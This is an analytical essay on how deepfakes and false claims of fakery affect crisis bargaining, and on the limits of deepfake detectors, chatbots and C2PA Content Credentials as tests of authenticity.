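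Leaders also seem unable to raise the penalty easily when they need it. Fearon's original article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), assumed that audience costs grow as a public confrontation goes on. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), point out that Tomz's experiments do not support this for the period before fighting starts. Displays of force did not increase the penalty for abandoning a verbal threat, though the penalty was higher for backing down after fighting had begun.

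If the critics are right, doubts about recordings can do little harm to threats, because audience costs already made few threats believable. In the worked example, with *a* at 4 instead of 10, the threat would not bind even if everyone knew the leader had made it.

If they are wrong, the harm could be considerable. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimated audience costs country by country and found that they depended partly on whether the press was free. They calculated that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall. Countries would start more disputes, knowing that they could commit themselves to stand firm, but they would also be more reluctant to challenge one another. Widespread doubt about what leaders said or did would presumably lower audience costs and so make the world less peaceful.

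### Willing senders and unwilling subjects

A leader who wants a rival to believe her can help authenticate her own message. She can repeat it the next day, sign it, have her ambassador deliver it, or say it in person to foreign reporters, as Netanyahu eventually did to show he was alive. A rival that is still unsure can ask her. Although a forger can imitate any single recording of her, he can't easily stop her from contradicting it.

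The subject of incriminating evidence will not help confirm it. A general recorded ordering a massacre will not repeat the order for the cameras, and his government will not hand over the original file or let investigators question his staff. Those who want to prove the recording authentic must do so without help from the people who could most easily confirm it. Deniability therefore harms accountability more directly than it harms sincere threats and promises.

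Evidence from the Cold War suggests that governments already relied on the more robust kinds of message. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They compared Soviet actions, public statements and private statements with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Actions affected those assessments most, and private statements affected them more than public ones, which contained more noise. A convincing fake of a Soviet speech would therefore have interfered with the kind of message that affected the White House's assessments least.

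Impostors use private channels too. The Lowy Institute notes that in 2025 somebody imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to get his counterparts to share information. An official who gets such a message can defeat most impostors by calling back on a number he already has. The call takes a few minutes, but during a missile attack he may have only a few minutes to respond.

A state willing to prove its intentions has more trouble reassuring a rival than frightening it. Yoder argues that a determined government can usually show its resolve in ways that would hurt only a less determined one. Reassuring gestures often hurt peaceful governments too, because a state that pulls back its troops is easier to attack. Some peaceful governments therefore hold back, which makes them look like aggressive ones. Video is a poor substitute for the gesture itself, because even genuine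 footage can mislead. In February 2022, about a week before Russia invaded Ukraine, its defence ministry released footage of tanks leaving Crimea by rail.

Threats also need reassurance. Yoder repeats Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target believes the unspoken second half, "and if you do I won't". A government that yields to a threat therefore urgently needs to prove it. If it dismantles a missile battery and sends pictures, the other side may suspect they are fake, or pretend to in order to attack anyway. A target that expects this has less reason to dismantle anything. But a government that does yield is at least willing to provide evidence, and can invite the other side to inspect the site.

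For unwilling subjects, the most encouraging evidence comes from political scientist Julia Morse's research on governments accused of breaking international rules. She found that "denials are easily countered by credible independent authorities", according to a university release that YubaNet republished. Governments had more success when they tried to redefine what the law allows. But an independent authority needs access to the evidence, and the accused government often controls that access. The US government, for example, controls access to its own records of the Minab strike.

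### How deniability could make war more likely

One danger is that fabricated evidence will cause a false alarm. In late 2025 NATO ran an experiment in which experienced military planners received accurate reports about a fictional region, mixed with deepfakes made by Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated news video and ordered military action based on it.

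That would be alarming if it were typical, but the only source is Reality Defender, which concluded that armed forces urgently need the kind of product it sells. Its account omits how many planners took part and how many were fooled. It also omits what planners did without the fake, so nobody can tell how much difference the video made. Ordering an attack in an exercise is also much easier than ordering a real one, which has to pass through lawyers, allies and several levels of command.

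Teaching officers to distrust video, the obvious remedy, will also slow their response to genuine footage of an attack. An aggressor seizing territory gains from every day the defender spends checking whether the invasion is real. A small landing on a disputed island might allow this kind of delay, though a large invasion would leave little room for it.

Doubt can also do damage when nobody knows whether a video is real. Byman and colleagues describe a stilted, expressionless video address by Gabon's president that may or may not have been a deepfake. Critics questioned whether he was fit to rule, and soldiers attempted a coup. A rival state might similarly doubt who is in charge of a country and whether its threats are still credible.

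Deniable evidence may affect allies more than any other audience. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and more than twenty countries expelled Russian officials. Small Wars Journal argues that Britain succeeded because it made its intelligence public. Public evidence does make it embarrassing for allies to do nothing, but the journal overstates the effect when it says they had "no choice but to act", since some expelled nobody. An ally that would rather stay out can avoid the embarrassment by plausibly claiming that the evidence is fake. A state that expects its allies to hesitate may give in, or it may strike first while it can still win alone.

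*Synthetic Deterrence* (2026), a paper for a conference of British scholars of international relations, makes the more speculative prediction that states will replace real demonstrations of military power with AI-generated simulations. Some may try, but the logic of costly signals suggests it won't work for long. A simulated missile test costs almost nothing, so a weak state can produce one as easily as a strong state, and a rival has no reason to be impressed unless its own sensors record a launch.

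### Deniability as a way out

Doubt can also prevent wars. A government that wants to avoid retaliating for an attack will find this easier if its public isn't sure the attack took place. In September 2016 India announced that its soldiers had raided militants across the Line of Control in Kashmir. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, which left it with nothing to retaliate for. Venezuela's claim that the American boat video was made with AI could have served the same purpose, although nothing shows that its government intended this.

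Rivals have sometimes cooperated to keep such a way out open. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War. The United States found out but kept the secret for about half a century, according to Lawfare's review of *Secret Wars*, a book by the political scientist Austin Carson. Carson argues that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions, and often keep quiet to limit the war. In a 2019 interview (*Austin Carson*, E-International Relations), he compares limited war to a play. The rival can see backstage, but the hawks in the audience can't, so they don't demand revenge. By keeping quiet, a state also signals to its rival that it wants to keep the war small.

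Privacy can help threats succeed too. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which the leader who receives a threat also has a domestic audience. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but the leader can give in to it without anyone at home knowing, which spares him the humiliation of backing down publicly. Kurizaki shows that these two effects can balance, making a private threat as compelling as a public one. His example is the Alaska boundary dispute, which the United States and Britain settled in 1903.

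Secrecy of this kind has become harder to keep. In 1951 a few governments could identify a Soviet pilot over Korea, whereas a bystander can now film a crashed aircraft and post the video within minutes. Calling leaked evidence fake can partly restore the secret. If a recording of a private threat appears online, the governments that made and received the threat can both call the recording a deepfake, and the target can still quietly give in.

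The comparison with Korea is limited because Washington and Moscow both knew what had happened and were lying to everyone else. If a government calls evidence fake and its rival can't tell whether the government believes that, the rival has no reason to read the denial as restraint and may see it as preparation for a surprise. A denial also fails as a way out of a crisis if the public doesn't accept it. Bereaved families can name the dead, and an opposition party may accuse the government of cowardice as well as lying.

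Carson himself warns of a moral hazard: if rivals help to conceal interventions, intervening becomes less risky and governments may do it more. Deniability could likewise encourage more attacks, raising the overall risk of a wider war even if each attack becomes less likely to start one. As an invented example, suppose that ten attacks each have a 10% chance of starting a wider war. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 65%. If deniability halves the risk of each attack but encourages governments to carry out 25 of them, the chance rises to about 72%.

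### What leaders know

Deniability can calm a crisis or make it worse, depending largely on who is confused about what happened. If only the public is confused, leaders have more freedom to back away from a war or to start one on a false pretext. If leaders are confused too, they may retaliate for an attack that never happened or ignore a real one.

Most existing theory concerns publics. Morse also co-wrote *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, an essay in the journal International Organization; UC Santa Barbara summarises the essay in *How information disorder shapes global politics*. The essay uses "information disorder" to mean a media environment in which anyone can publish cheaply, falsehoods spread fast and algorithms favour the most sensational content. This makes it harder for citizens to learn what their leaders have done and to punish them for it. The essay predicts that democracies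 will therefore lose some of their advantage in crisis bargaining, because voters' ability to punish a bluff was supposed to make their leaders' threats credible. It predicts that autocracies will suffer less, since they already control much of what their people see.

The prediction depends on the theory of audience costs. If Snyder and Borghard are right, democracies never had much of this advantage to lose. The essay's argument about broken rules doesn't depend on that theory. Governments comply with international rules partly to avoid a backlash, and a government that can invent a persuasive excuse for a violation and support it with doctored video has less backlash to fear.

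Morse and her co-author call the effect of false information on political elites a key area of uncertainty, and say there is comparatively little evidence on how it affects foreign policy decisions or bargaining between states. Intelligence reports and officials who vet information should protect leaders, but some leaders still hold on to beliefs that their own agencies contradict. The Berlin documents suggest that a White House can pay more attention to actions and private messages than to public statements. But those documents are more than sixty years old, from a time before a president could watch unvetted videos on a phone.

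Research on decision-makers has not tested what officials do when a rival calls genuine evidence fake. The interviews with British MPs concerned empty threats, and the NATO experiment tested whether planners would believe a fake. A wargame could test this by showing every team the same authentic video of an attack and the same denial, and giving only half the teams an intelligence report that confirms the attack.

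## Detectors and chatbots as judges of authenticity

Anyone who doubts a video from a war can upload it to a detector and get an answer within seconds. In March 2026, X users uploaded a video of Netanyahu in a café to Hive, a commercial detector, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. They shared the result as proof that he was dead. The video was genuine, as Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) explain in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources.

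A reliable detector would remove much of the liar's dividend, because people could quickly disprove false claims of fakery. Existing detectors are far from reliable, and war footage is among the hardest material for them to classify.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

A video detector usually takes a few still frames from a clip and converts each into a long list of numbers. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that uses 11 frames. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of clue that such software can use. A single frame may show a badly blended edge around a face. The shape of the face may shift slightly between frames. The finest detail may contain regular patterns that generators leave and cameras don't, and the eyes or lips may move unnaturally. The software usually learns from thousands of clips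 labelled real or generated rather than from rules written by programmers, so its developers may not know exactly what it has learned.

The detector then combines the numbers into a score, which many tools display as a percentage. The percentage looks like the probability that the clip is fake, but it can be only if the clip comes from a mix of real and fake material like the one the developers used. That is unlikely for a phone video of an air strike.

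A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Blachez and colleagues counted any score of 50% or more as "AI-generated". Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of genuine clips as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips.

A detection threshold that works on one collection of footage can fail badly on another. In *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), several detectors set to flag 5% of the genuine clips in one collection as synthetic flagged 15% or more of those in another, and in the worst case every clip. Changing the compression format or frame rate of genuine clips shifted the error rate by tens of percentage points.

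Detectors can learn where clips came from instead of how they were made. In one large test collection, counting the types of frame stored in each file separated real clips from generated ones almost perfectly, without examining the picture. Resetting the detectors' threshold using genuine clips from a new source brought false alarms back down to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer fakes. In the first hours of a crisis, investigators may not have enough verified footage from the area to reset the threshold.

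### Why war footage is difficult

Compression makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, including many traces of generation. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that ordinary JPEG compression or image enhancement could sharply reduce detectors' performance. The head of ZeroGPT, one of the companies in the NewsGuard audit, said that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur could also cause detectors to flag genuine images as synthetic. He added that news images from conflict zones often have several of these features.

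Blurring kept a detection tool from verifying video of the second American boat strike. On 15 September 2025 President Trump said that US forces had hit another boat from Venezuela and killed three men, and he posted a nearly 30-second video. According to Reuters' *Trump says US struck another Venezuelan drug vessel, killing three* (2025), the agency ran the video through the tool but could not confirm whether it had been manipulated, because part of the picture was blurred. Armed forces have legitimate reasons to blur footage, such as hiding their sensors' capabilities, but a forger could use the same blur to hide mistakes. In either case, the software has little left to examine.

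Well-meant editing can also make genuine images look fake. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes someone who used software to sharpen low-resolution photographs at an earlier stage of the Israel-Hamas war. The sharpened photographs looked synthetic, and commentators accused the person of sharing AI fakes. Blachez and colleagues asked chatbots to improve the lighting and blur the backgrounds in 15 genuine images. Detectors then labelled between 27% and 93% of the edited images AI-generated, depending on the detector. The detectors evidently use different thresholds for how much editing makes a photograph "AI", and a denier can exploit the strictest one.

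Reposting can also hide fakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulated the way a video changes as it spreads by compressing clips again, halving their resolution, reducing their frame rate and adding a fake news badge. Across five setups of AI models trained to detect generated video, the share of fakes caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%, because the models now classified almost everything as real. Adding the badge to clips that had only been recompressed reduced detection from 29.9% to 14.0%.

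New generators also make detectors less effective, but more gradually. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested detectors on pictures that had circulated on X. One detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI-generated pictures from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025.

### Measured error rates

Several tests from 2026 used images or footage resembling what people dispute in a crisis. The most direct, the NewsGuard audit, tested five commercial tools on 15 genuine images of the Iran war. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 fakes that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs, with public affairs and conflict the largest category in both sets. Chrysidis and colleagues used about 21,700 images, half of them genuine. Liang and colleagues used 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and made fakes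 by giving video generators the first frame of each clip.

| Test | Tools | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blachez and colleagues | Five commercial image detectors | 33% to 100% of heavily altered images | 0% to 40% |
| Yu and colleagues | Ten image detectors | 16% to 38% | 2% to 26% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Three image detectors | 41% to 53% | 25% to 31% |
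| Liang and colleagues | Seven video detectors | 3% to 8%, averaged for each generator | 5%, fixed by the researchers |

The bottom row is the most discouraging. If a detector flags 5% of genuine clips and about 5% of fakes, a flag is no evidence that a clip is fake. The test was demanding because each fake began with a real frame, but a forger could do the same with any news photograph. People also had trouble with the clips. In 22.8% of their judgments on genuine ones, reviewers said AI had generated them.

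Some of these figures may be too pessimistic. Chrysidis and colleagues relied partly on an AI model to decide which images were genuine, and a manual check found that about 8% of the labels in that group were wrong. Most of the detectors in the lower three rows came from academic research, and paid tools are often better. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that paid tools did better on political deepfakes, although even they struggled.

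In the NewsGuard audit, Hive and Sightengine wrongly flagged none of the 15 genuine images. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a tool that wrongly flags 10% of such images would still have a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 15. Sightengine missed ten of the 15 heavily altered images. ScamAI caught 12 of those but wrongly flagged six of the genuine images.

The five tools together wrongly flagged genuine images as synthetic 13% of the time. A denier can try all five and publish only the result he likes. If each tool had that error rate and their mistakes were unrelated, about half of all genuine images would get at least one flag.

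### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector's flags can be misleading when most of the material is genuine. Suppose investigators have 1,000 clips from a war, of which 200 are synthetic. Their detector catches 90% of the fakes, or 180, and wrongly flags 5% of the 800 genuine clips, or 40. About 18% of the 220 flagged clips are genuine.

If the footage is dark and heavily compressed and the false-positive rate rises to 20%, the detector still catches 180 fakes but also flags 160 genuine clips. Of the 340 flagged clips, 47% are genuine, so a flagged clip is only slightly more likely to be fake than genuine. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of a flag has fallen from 18 to 4.5.

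A rate of 20% is plausible. In *CivicBench*, published detectors with a target of 5% flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of genuine political footage as synthetic. Much of that footage came from official sources such as the White House and the Kremlin, and was probably clearer than what a frightened witness records at night.

### Asking a chatbot

Unlike a dedicated detector, a chatbot generates a plausible reply from the user's question, what it can make out in the picture and sometimes a web search. It performs no forensic test unless its developers have connected it to forensic software, but it can still write fluently about shadows and pixels. The tone of its reply is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, as with Grok's verdicts on Netanyahu's videos and the Gemini text that Venezuela's minister posted.

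Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that chatbots rely partly on watermarks and on whatever surrounds a picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rejected a fake picture of a train, citing the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. When the researchers cropped out the watermark, the model accepted the picture as plausible news footage. It caught 62% of 126 fakes inside posts or collages, but only 34% when the researchers cropped away the surroundings.

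Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found for NewsGuard that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini failed to identify Sora videos without watermarks as AI-generated 95%, 92.5% and 78% of the time, respectively. Chatbots are also bad at tracing genuine pictures. AFP reported that Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists, and none correctly identified where the pictures came from.

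Chatbots' answers also depend on how people ask. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a small version of the Chinese model Qwen caught 85.2% of fake videos when asked for a simple verdict, but only 5.5% when asked for a structured diagnosis. Larger models' results varied less with the question but were not necessarily accurate. GPT-5.5 labelled almost every video real and caught under 5% of the fakes. When asked for a numerical rating, however, it tended to score generated clips higher than genuine ones, so its ratings held some useful information that its verdicts left out. The open-source investigator Tal Hagin, quoted by Tuquero, says accuracy also depends on how good and how recent a chatbot's training data is, so a new model or a new news report can change the answer.

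General-purpose models outperformed dedicated image detectors in Yu and colleagues' test. They caught 52% of fakes on average and wrongly flagged 6% of genuine photographs, compared with 28% and 12% for the detectors. Part of their advantage came from information about events. One model, Kimi, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. Such information helps least in a sudden crisis, when nobody has yet reported what happened. It can even lead a model to reject genuine evidence, because the first real picture of a surprise attack shows something that no earlier report supports.

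### Forensic-looking charts in the Iran war

During the 2026 Iran war, some users didn't just quote a detector but published what looked like their own laboratory results. For example, the heat maps used against Erfan Kouchari's photographs of a Tehran bomb site came from a self-described visual effects artist, who posted them with replies from Gemini and ChatGPT.

A real forensic heat map uses colour to show which parts of an image look irregular. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who examined the maps in this case for anlen and Alimardani, said they picked out no meaningful features. He added that detectors of AI-generated images usually judge the whole picture, whereas maps of small areas are more typical of tools for finding older kinds of retouching. Another expert, İlke Demir, thought AI had generated the heat maps themselves, and pointed to a legend that read "Low / High / Map". Much better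 evidence was already available in pictures that a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had taken of the same scene seconds later from a different position.

On 9 March a group calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute attacked a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran after the naming of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. It used error level analysis, a real technique that resaves a picture and maps how much each part changes. A pasted-in area may change differently from the rest. But the group had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons. Taking a screenshot creates new compression patterns, so the map could not show whether anyone had altered the original.

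The group also published a "normal map", which video game designers use to simulate light falling on a surface. It turns changes in a photograph's brightness into striking colours, but it cannot detect AI. The thread got more than 600,000 views. According to anlen and Alimardani, many in the Iranian diaspora accepted its conclusion, though the two have no survey to show how many.

Such charts make a denial look as though it rests on evidence. A coloured map seems to let viewers see the proof for themselves instead of having to trust the speaker, but few of them know what a real one should look like.

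### Detectors in expert hands

Specialists can get much more from the same kinds of software. The three teams that examined the café video through WITNESS used tools that looked for face swaps, mismatched lip movements and unusual patterns in fine detail, according to Chowdhury. Other tools checked whether the man's facial movements and gaze were consistent. When some tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, the experts looked for an ordinary explanation and found one, whereas X users had accepted Hive's score as final.

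Detectors can also help investigators decide which of several thousand clips to examine first. A mistake then only wastes some time, as long as a person checks the clip before anyone announces a result.

Using several tools helps less than it might seem, because they often make the same mistakes. For 37% of the fakes in Yu and colleagues' collection, at least three quarters of the 24 systems tested answered "real". Five tools finding no sign of fakery may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

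A clean result from a detector is especially weak evidence that a picture is authentic when someone may have altered only part of it. In tests for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), most detectors accepted a picture of an arrested woman that the White House had altered and posted. Yu and colleagues tested 20 edited photographs alongside their originals, and in 17 cases most systems accepted both versions. In one, someone had erased two parked vehicles and submitted the picture as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. A similar edit could erase a missile launcher from a picture of a schoolyard and change whom viewers blame for a strike.

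Some tools search for a hidden watermark that an AI company embeds in its images. Finding one is strong evidence that the company's software was involved, but failing to find one proves little. EBU Spotlight reports that Meta's tool missed some of the company's own AI images after Reuters journalists cropped them. A forger can also choose a generator that adds no watermark.

A clean result from a detector may add little evidence that a clip is genuine, as the invented collection of 1,000 clips shows. If the detector performed like the average image detector in Yu and colleagues' test, it would clear 145 of the 200 fakes and 707 of the 800 genuine clips. About 17% of the cleared clips would then be fake, compared with 20% of the whole collection.

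Even a correct finding that nobody manipulated a picture leaves the caption unchecked, as *Fact or Fake?* (2026) points out.

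## Content Credentials: signing a recording when it is made

A detector has to infer where a recording came from using the finished file, which is often a compressed copy of a copy. A camera could instead record a picture's origin when it takes the picture, and sign that record so that any later change can be detected. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) argue that a signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against false claims of fakery.

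Microsoft has a stake in this because it helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group that develops the leading format for such records. Adobe, Google, Meta and Amazon also take part. C2PA calls the signed records Content Credentials and published the current version of its specification, 2.4, in April 2026.

### One photograph, from camera to viewer

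Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a bombed bridge with a phone that supports Content Credentials. The phone first calculates a hash of the file. It skips a few parts of the file, including the space where the finished record will go, because a record can't contain a hash of itself.

The phone then adds assertions, C2PA's term for statements about the file. An assertion might state that a camera captured the picture, and others can give the time, the place and the phone model. According to C2PA, the signer vouches only for the assertions listed as its own, not for those gathered from elsewhere, which the record can also hold.

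Next, the phone hashes the assertions, lists those hashes in a short document and signs it with a secret key, ideally one stored in a protected chip. If anyone later changes the stated time or place, its hash will no longer match the signed one. The signed bundle, or manifest, is usually stored in the picture file.

A viewer also needs to know whose key it was. This information is in a certificate, a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers use the same system to check websites. A camera's certificate normally identifies the device or its software, not the photographer. The phone can also get a timestamp from an independent service, which signs the date so that nobody has to rely on the phone's own clock.

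At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture. Her software hashes the new version, records the crop and adds a second manifest, with its own signature, that contains the first. Readers have only the cropped picture, so they can't check the first signature against the original. The editing software does this when the editor opens the file and records the result, and readers have to trust that it did so properly. If somebody had earlier altered the picture in a program that ignores credentials, the next signer would implicitly vouch for that change too.

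Finally, a reader's software checks the record. Docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, a page of programming documentation, lists the possible results. A record is well-formed if software can read it and its structure follows the rules. It is valid if the signature and hashes also check out. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to an authority on a trust list. This last check matters because a forger can produce a valid record with a certificate he issued himself. C2PA maintains the main list, but a news organisation or a foreign ministry could use its own.

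### What a pass proves

A trusted result is evidence that a particular device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. C2PA acknowledges that provenance information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". The scene may still be staged or the caption false, as with any digitally signed file. National cybersecurity agencies have warned that legitimate signers can sign misleading statements, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes.

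Credentials could still expose some false captions. When an account on X presented a recording of a missile over Zanjan as a misfired rocket at Minab, fact-checkers had to identify the place from mountains and a dental clinic. A signed location in the recording's credentials would have given them a much quicker lead.

They would also make the simplest denial harder. If the photograph of the bridge passes, a government that wants to dismiss it can no longer just say that AI can make anything. It has to claim that somebody staged the scene, photographed a screen or got hold of a signing key. Those claims are more specific, so other evidence is more likely to refute them. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the signature lowers the probability that such a file would exist without the bombing, but only to the extent that those other methods are difficult, and some have turned out to be fairly easy.

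### Lost records

The most common failure is losing the record, called a manifest. A screenshot is a new file without the manifest, and converting a video to another format can also remove it. Most uploads to online platforms strip it, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. So even if a witness signs a video correctly, the public may see only an unsigned copy.

C2PA's remedy is to store a second copy of the manifest online and mark the picture with an invisible watermark that points to that copy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that the watermark holds less information than the manifest but may survive a screenshot and lead back to the full manifest.

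Using a watermark to recover a missing manifest is of limited help once a platform has compressed the video. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, which are approximate hashes used to find similar pictures. Only two situations gave them high confidence: the manifest was attached and matched the file, or the watermark led to a stored manifest that matched the file exactly. Compression changes the video's hash, so the platform's copy fails both tests. An investigator can still follow the watermark to the record and compare the two versions by eye, but most viewers won't do this.

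### Forged records

A forger can display a fake on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The signature will be genuine, and it will be true that a camera took the picture. Cameras that measure depth could reveal that the subject was flat, but not all cameras measure it.

Nikon's experience was worse. It launched an authenticity service for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). The following month Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, found that he could make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes his method. He generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's own file format with the help of a second camera that had no signing feature, and then used the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode. The Z6III signed an exact digital copy of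 the image without Horshack having to extract the secret key.

Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. It then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking a certificate is supposed to make all checking software stop trusting its key. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that the revocation had not worked. Months after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on an AI image as valid. A second tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

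Part of the cause is that the specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional. C2PA made it optional to protect privacy, because querying a certificate's status can reveal what the user is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues answer that software could download a list of revoked certificates and check it privately, but C2PA forbids such lists.

Even a revocation that works can invalidate the certificates behind genuine photographs, as Nikon's did. C2PA points out that when a thief steals a key on a known date, viewers can keep trusting signatures with earlier timestamps. Timestamps are little help with Nikon's flaw, which may have existed since the launch. A government accused based on a Nikon photograph from September 2025 could have correctly said that people knew how to forge Nikon's signatures.

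Golaszewski and colleagues also changed details that could matter in a crisis. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so they could replace it without the checking tools detecting the change. An honest timestamp service would only issue a later date than the original, but that is enough to make footage of last month's explosion look like today's. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the location is stored in a part of the file that the hash skips, so that users can delete it without breaking the signature. The researchers inserted a false location, and a C2PA-approved checker displayed it without a warning.

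The paper concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of its suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of the remaining concerns. One author works for the US National Security Agency, so readers in Tehran may distrust the paper, but they could repeat many of the tests with public tools.

### Making a genuine picture look synthetic

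A credential can also help someone discredit a genuine picture. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes an authentic photograph and uses an AI tool to erase something trivial. The tool adds an accurate signed record that AI altered the picture. If a platform reduces this record to an "AI" label, it in effect tells its users that the photograph is fake.

Whoever added a third leg to the picture of the injured man at Al Shifa Hospital needed people to notice the alteration. An edit made to trigger a Content Credentials label can be invisible, because the label itself makes viewers doubt the picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers the original picture and the area that changed, so that they can see how little the change matters. That requires platforms to keep the full record and viewers to click on it.

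### Who controls the camera

Signing is safest in a data centre, where the administrators have good reason to protect the keys. Young and colleagues think it is least safe on equipment that its owner fully controls, such as an ordinary personal computer. A modern phone is in between, since it can usually detect tampering with its operating system. Young and colleagues also think an ordinary offline camera cannot offer high confidence without a secure chip.

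War often makes it harder for witnesses to sign their recordings. Iran's authorities shut down the internet on the day of the Minab strike, so bystanders there could not have used an online signing service. Young and colleagues want secure offline signing to become widely available.

They also expect that sophisticated attackers, including states, will be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. In a dispute between governments, one of the parties may be such an attacker. A state that signs its own footage owns the camera and can spend months taking it apart. Treaty monitors face the same difficulty when they leave sensors on another state's territory. The state's signature may reasonably convince its own citizens that a clip came from the defence ministry, but a rival learns very little from it. In Jervis's terms, a device signature is an index only for observers who think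 the owner couldn't have forged it.

### Old signatures

Signing certificates expire, sometimes within months. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state that passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. War crimes cases can take much longer than that. A trusted timestamp is meant to solve this problem. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, viewers can accept a signature indefinitely if the timestamp shows that the camera signed while the certificate was valid. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for the services that issue timestamps (C2PA, 2025).

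A more serious danger is that an attacker breaks the mathematics behind the signatures. This might let him work out a camera's secret key from its public certificate. He could then sign a fake in 2030 that looked as though the camera had signed it in 2026. Both the forgeries and the genuine recordings from 2026 would pass verification, so viewers would need some other way to tell them apart.

A timestamp issued before a signing method is broken can show that a signature existed when nobody could forge one. But a timestamp is itself a signature, so an attacker can forge it too if it relies on the broken method. An archive therefore has to get a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, while the old one is still secure. A timestamp added after the break only proves that the file existed on the new date. Before the break, the archive can also check the old record and re-sign the file with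 its own newer key. People who look at the file decades later would then be trusting the archive's word about what it received and when.

C2PA plans to support ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, once common software libraries support it reliably. That will protect new recordings, but somebody still has to renew the protection on old ones, and archives of atrocity footage often depend on small charities.

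Even if no one had broken the signature scheme, people might come to suspect that governments knew of secret weaknesses in it. An accused state could then say that its enemy had forged the signature, and outsiders would have no easy way to check. The claim would resemble Assad's remark about forgery, but it would be about a signature instead of a photograph.

### Adoption and law in 2026

By January 2026, Google's Pixel 10 phones and several cameras, including the Leica M11-P and Canon's EOS R1, supported Content Credentials. YouTube and LinkedIn had adopted the standard by March 2025, according to WITNESS's *Tomorrow's great digital divide* (2025). Young and colleagues found that platforms displayed the credentials in very different ways, and they expected most files to carry no credentials for now.

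C2PA started a programme to certify products in 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues object that it relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't examine their code.

C2PA announced that version 2.3 also allowed broadcasters to sign live video. This could help a leader whose appearances people dismiss as deepfakes, but it matters who signs. A signature from Netanyahu's office would not have reassured sceptics who thought the office was hiding his death. Signed live video from several rival broadcasters would have been better evidence.

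Most of the new laws concern the output of AI tools rather than genuine recordings. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The Act's transparency rules start at the beginning of August 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*. China requires providers to label AI-generated material and keep logs, and prohibits anyone from removing the labels. Forgers can still avoid the marks by using open-source software.

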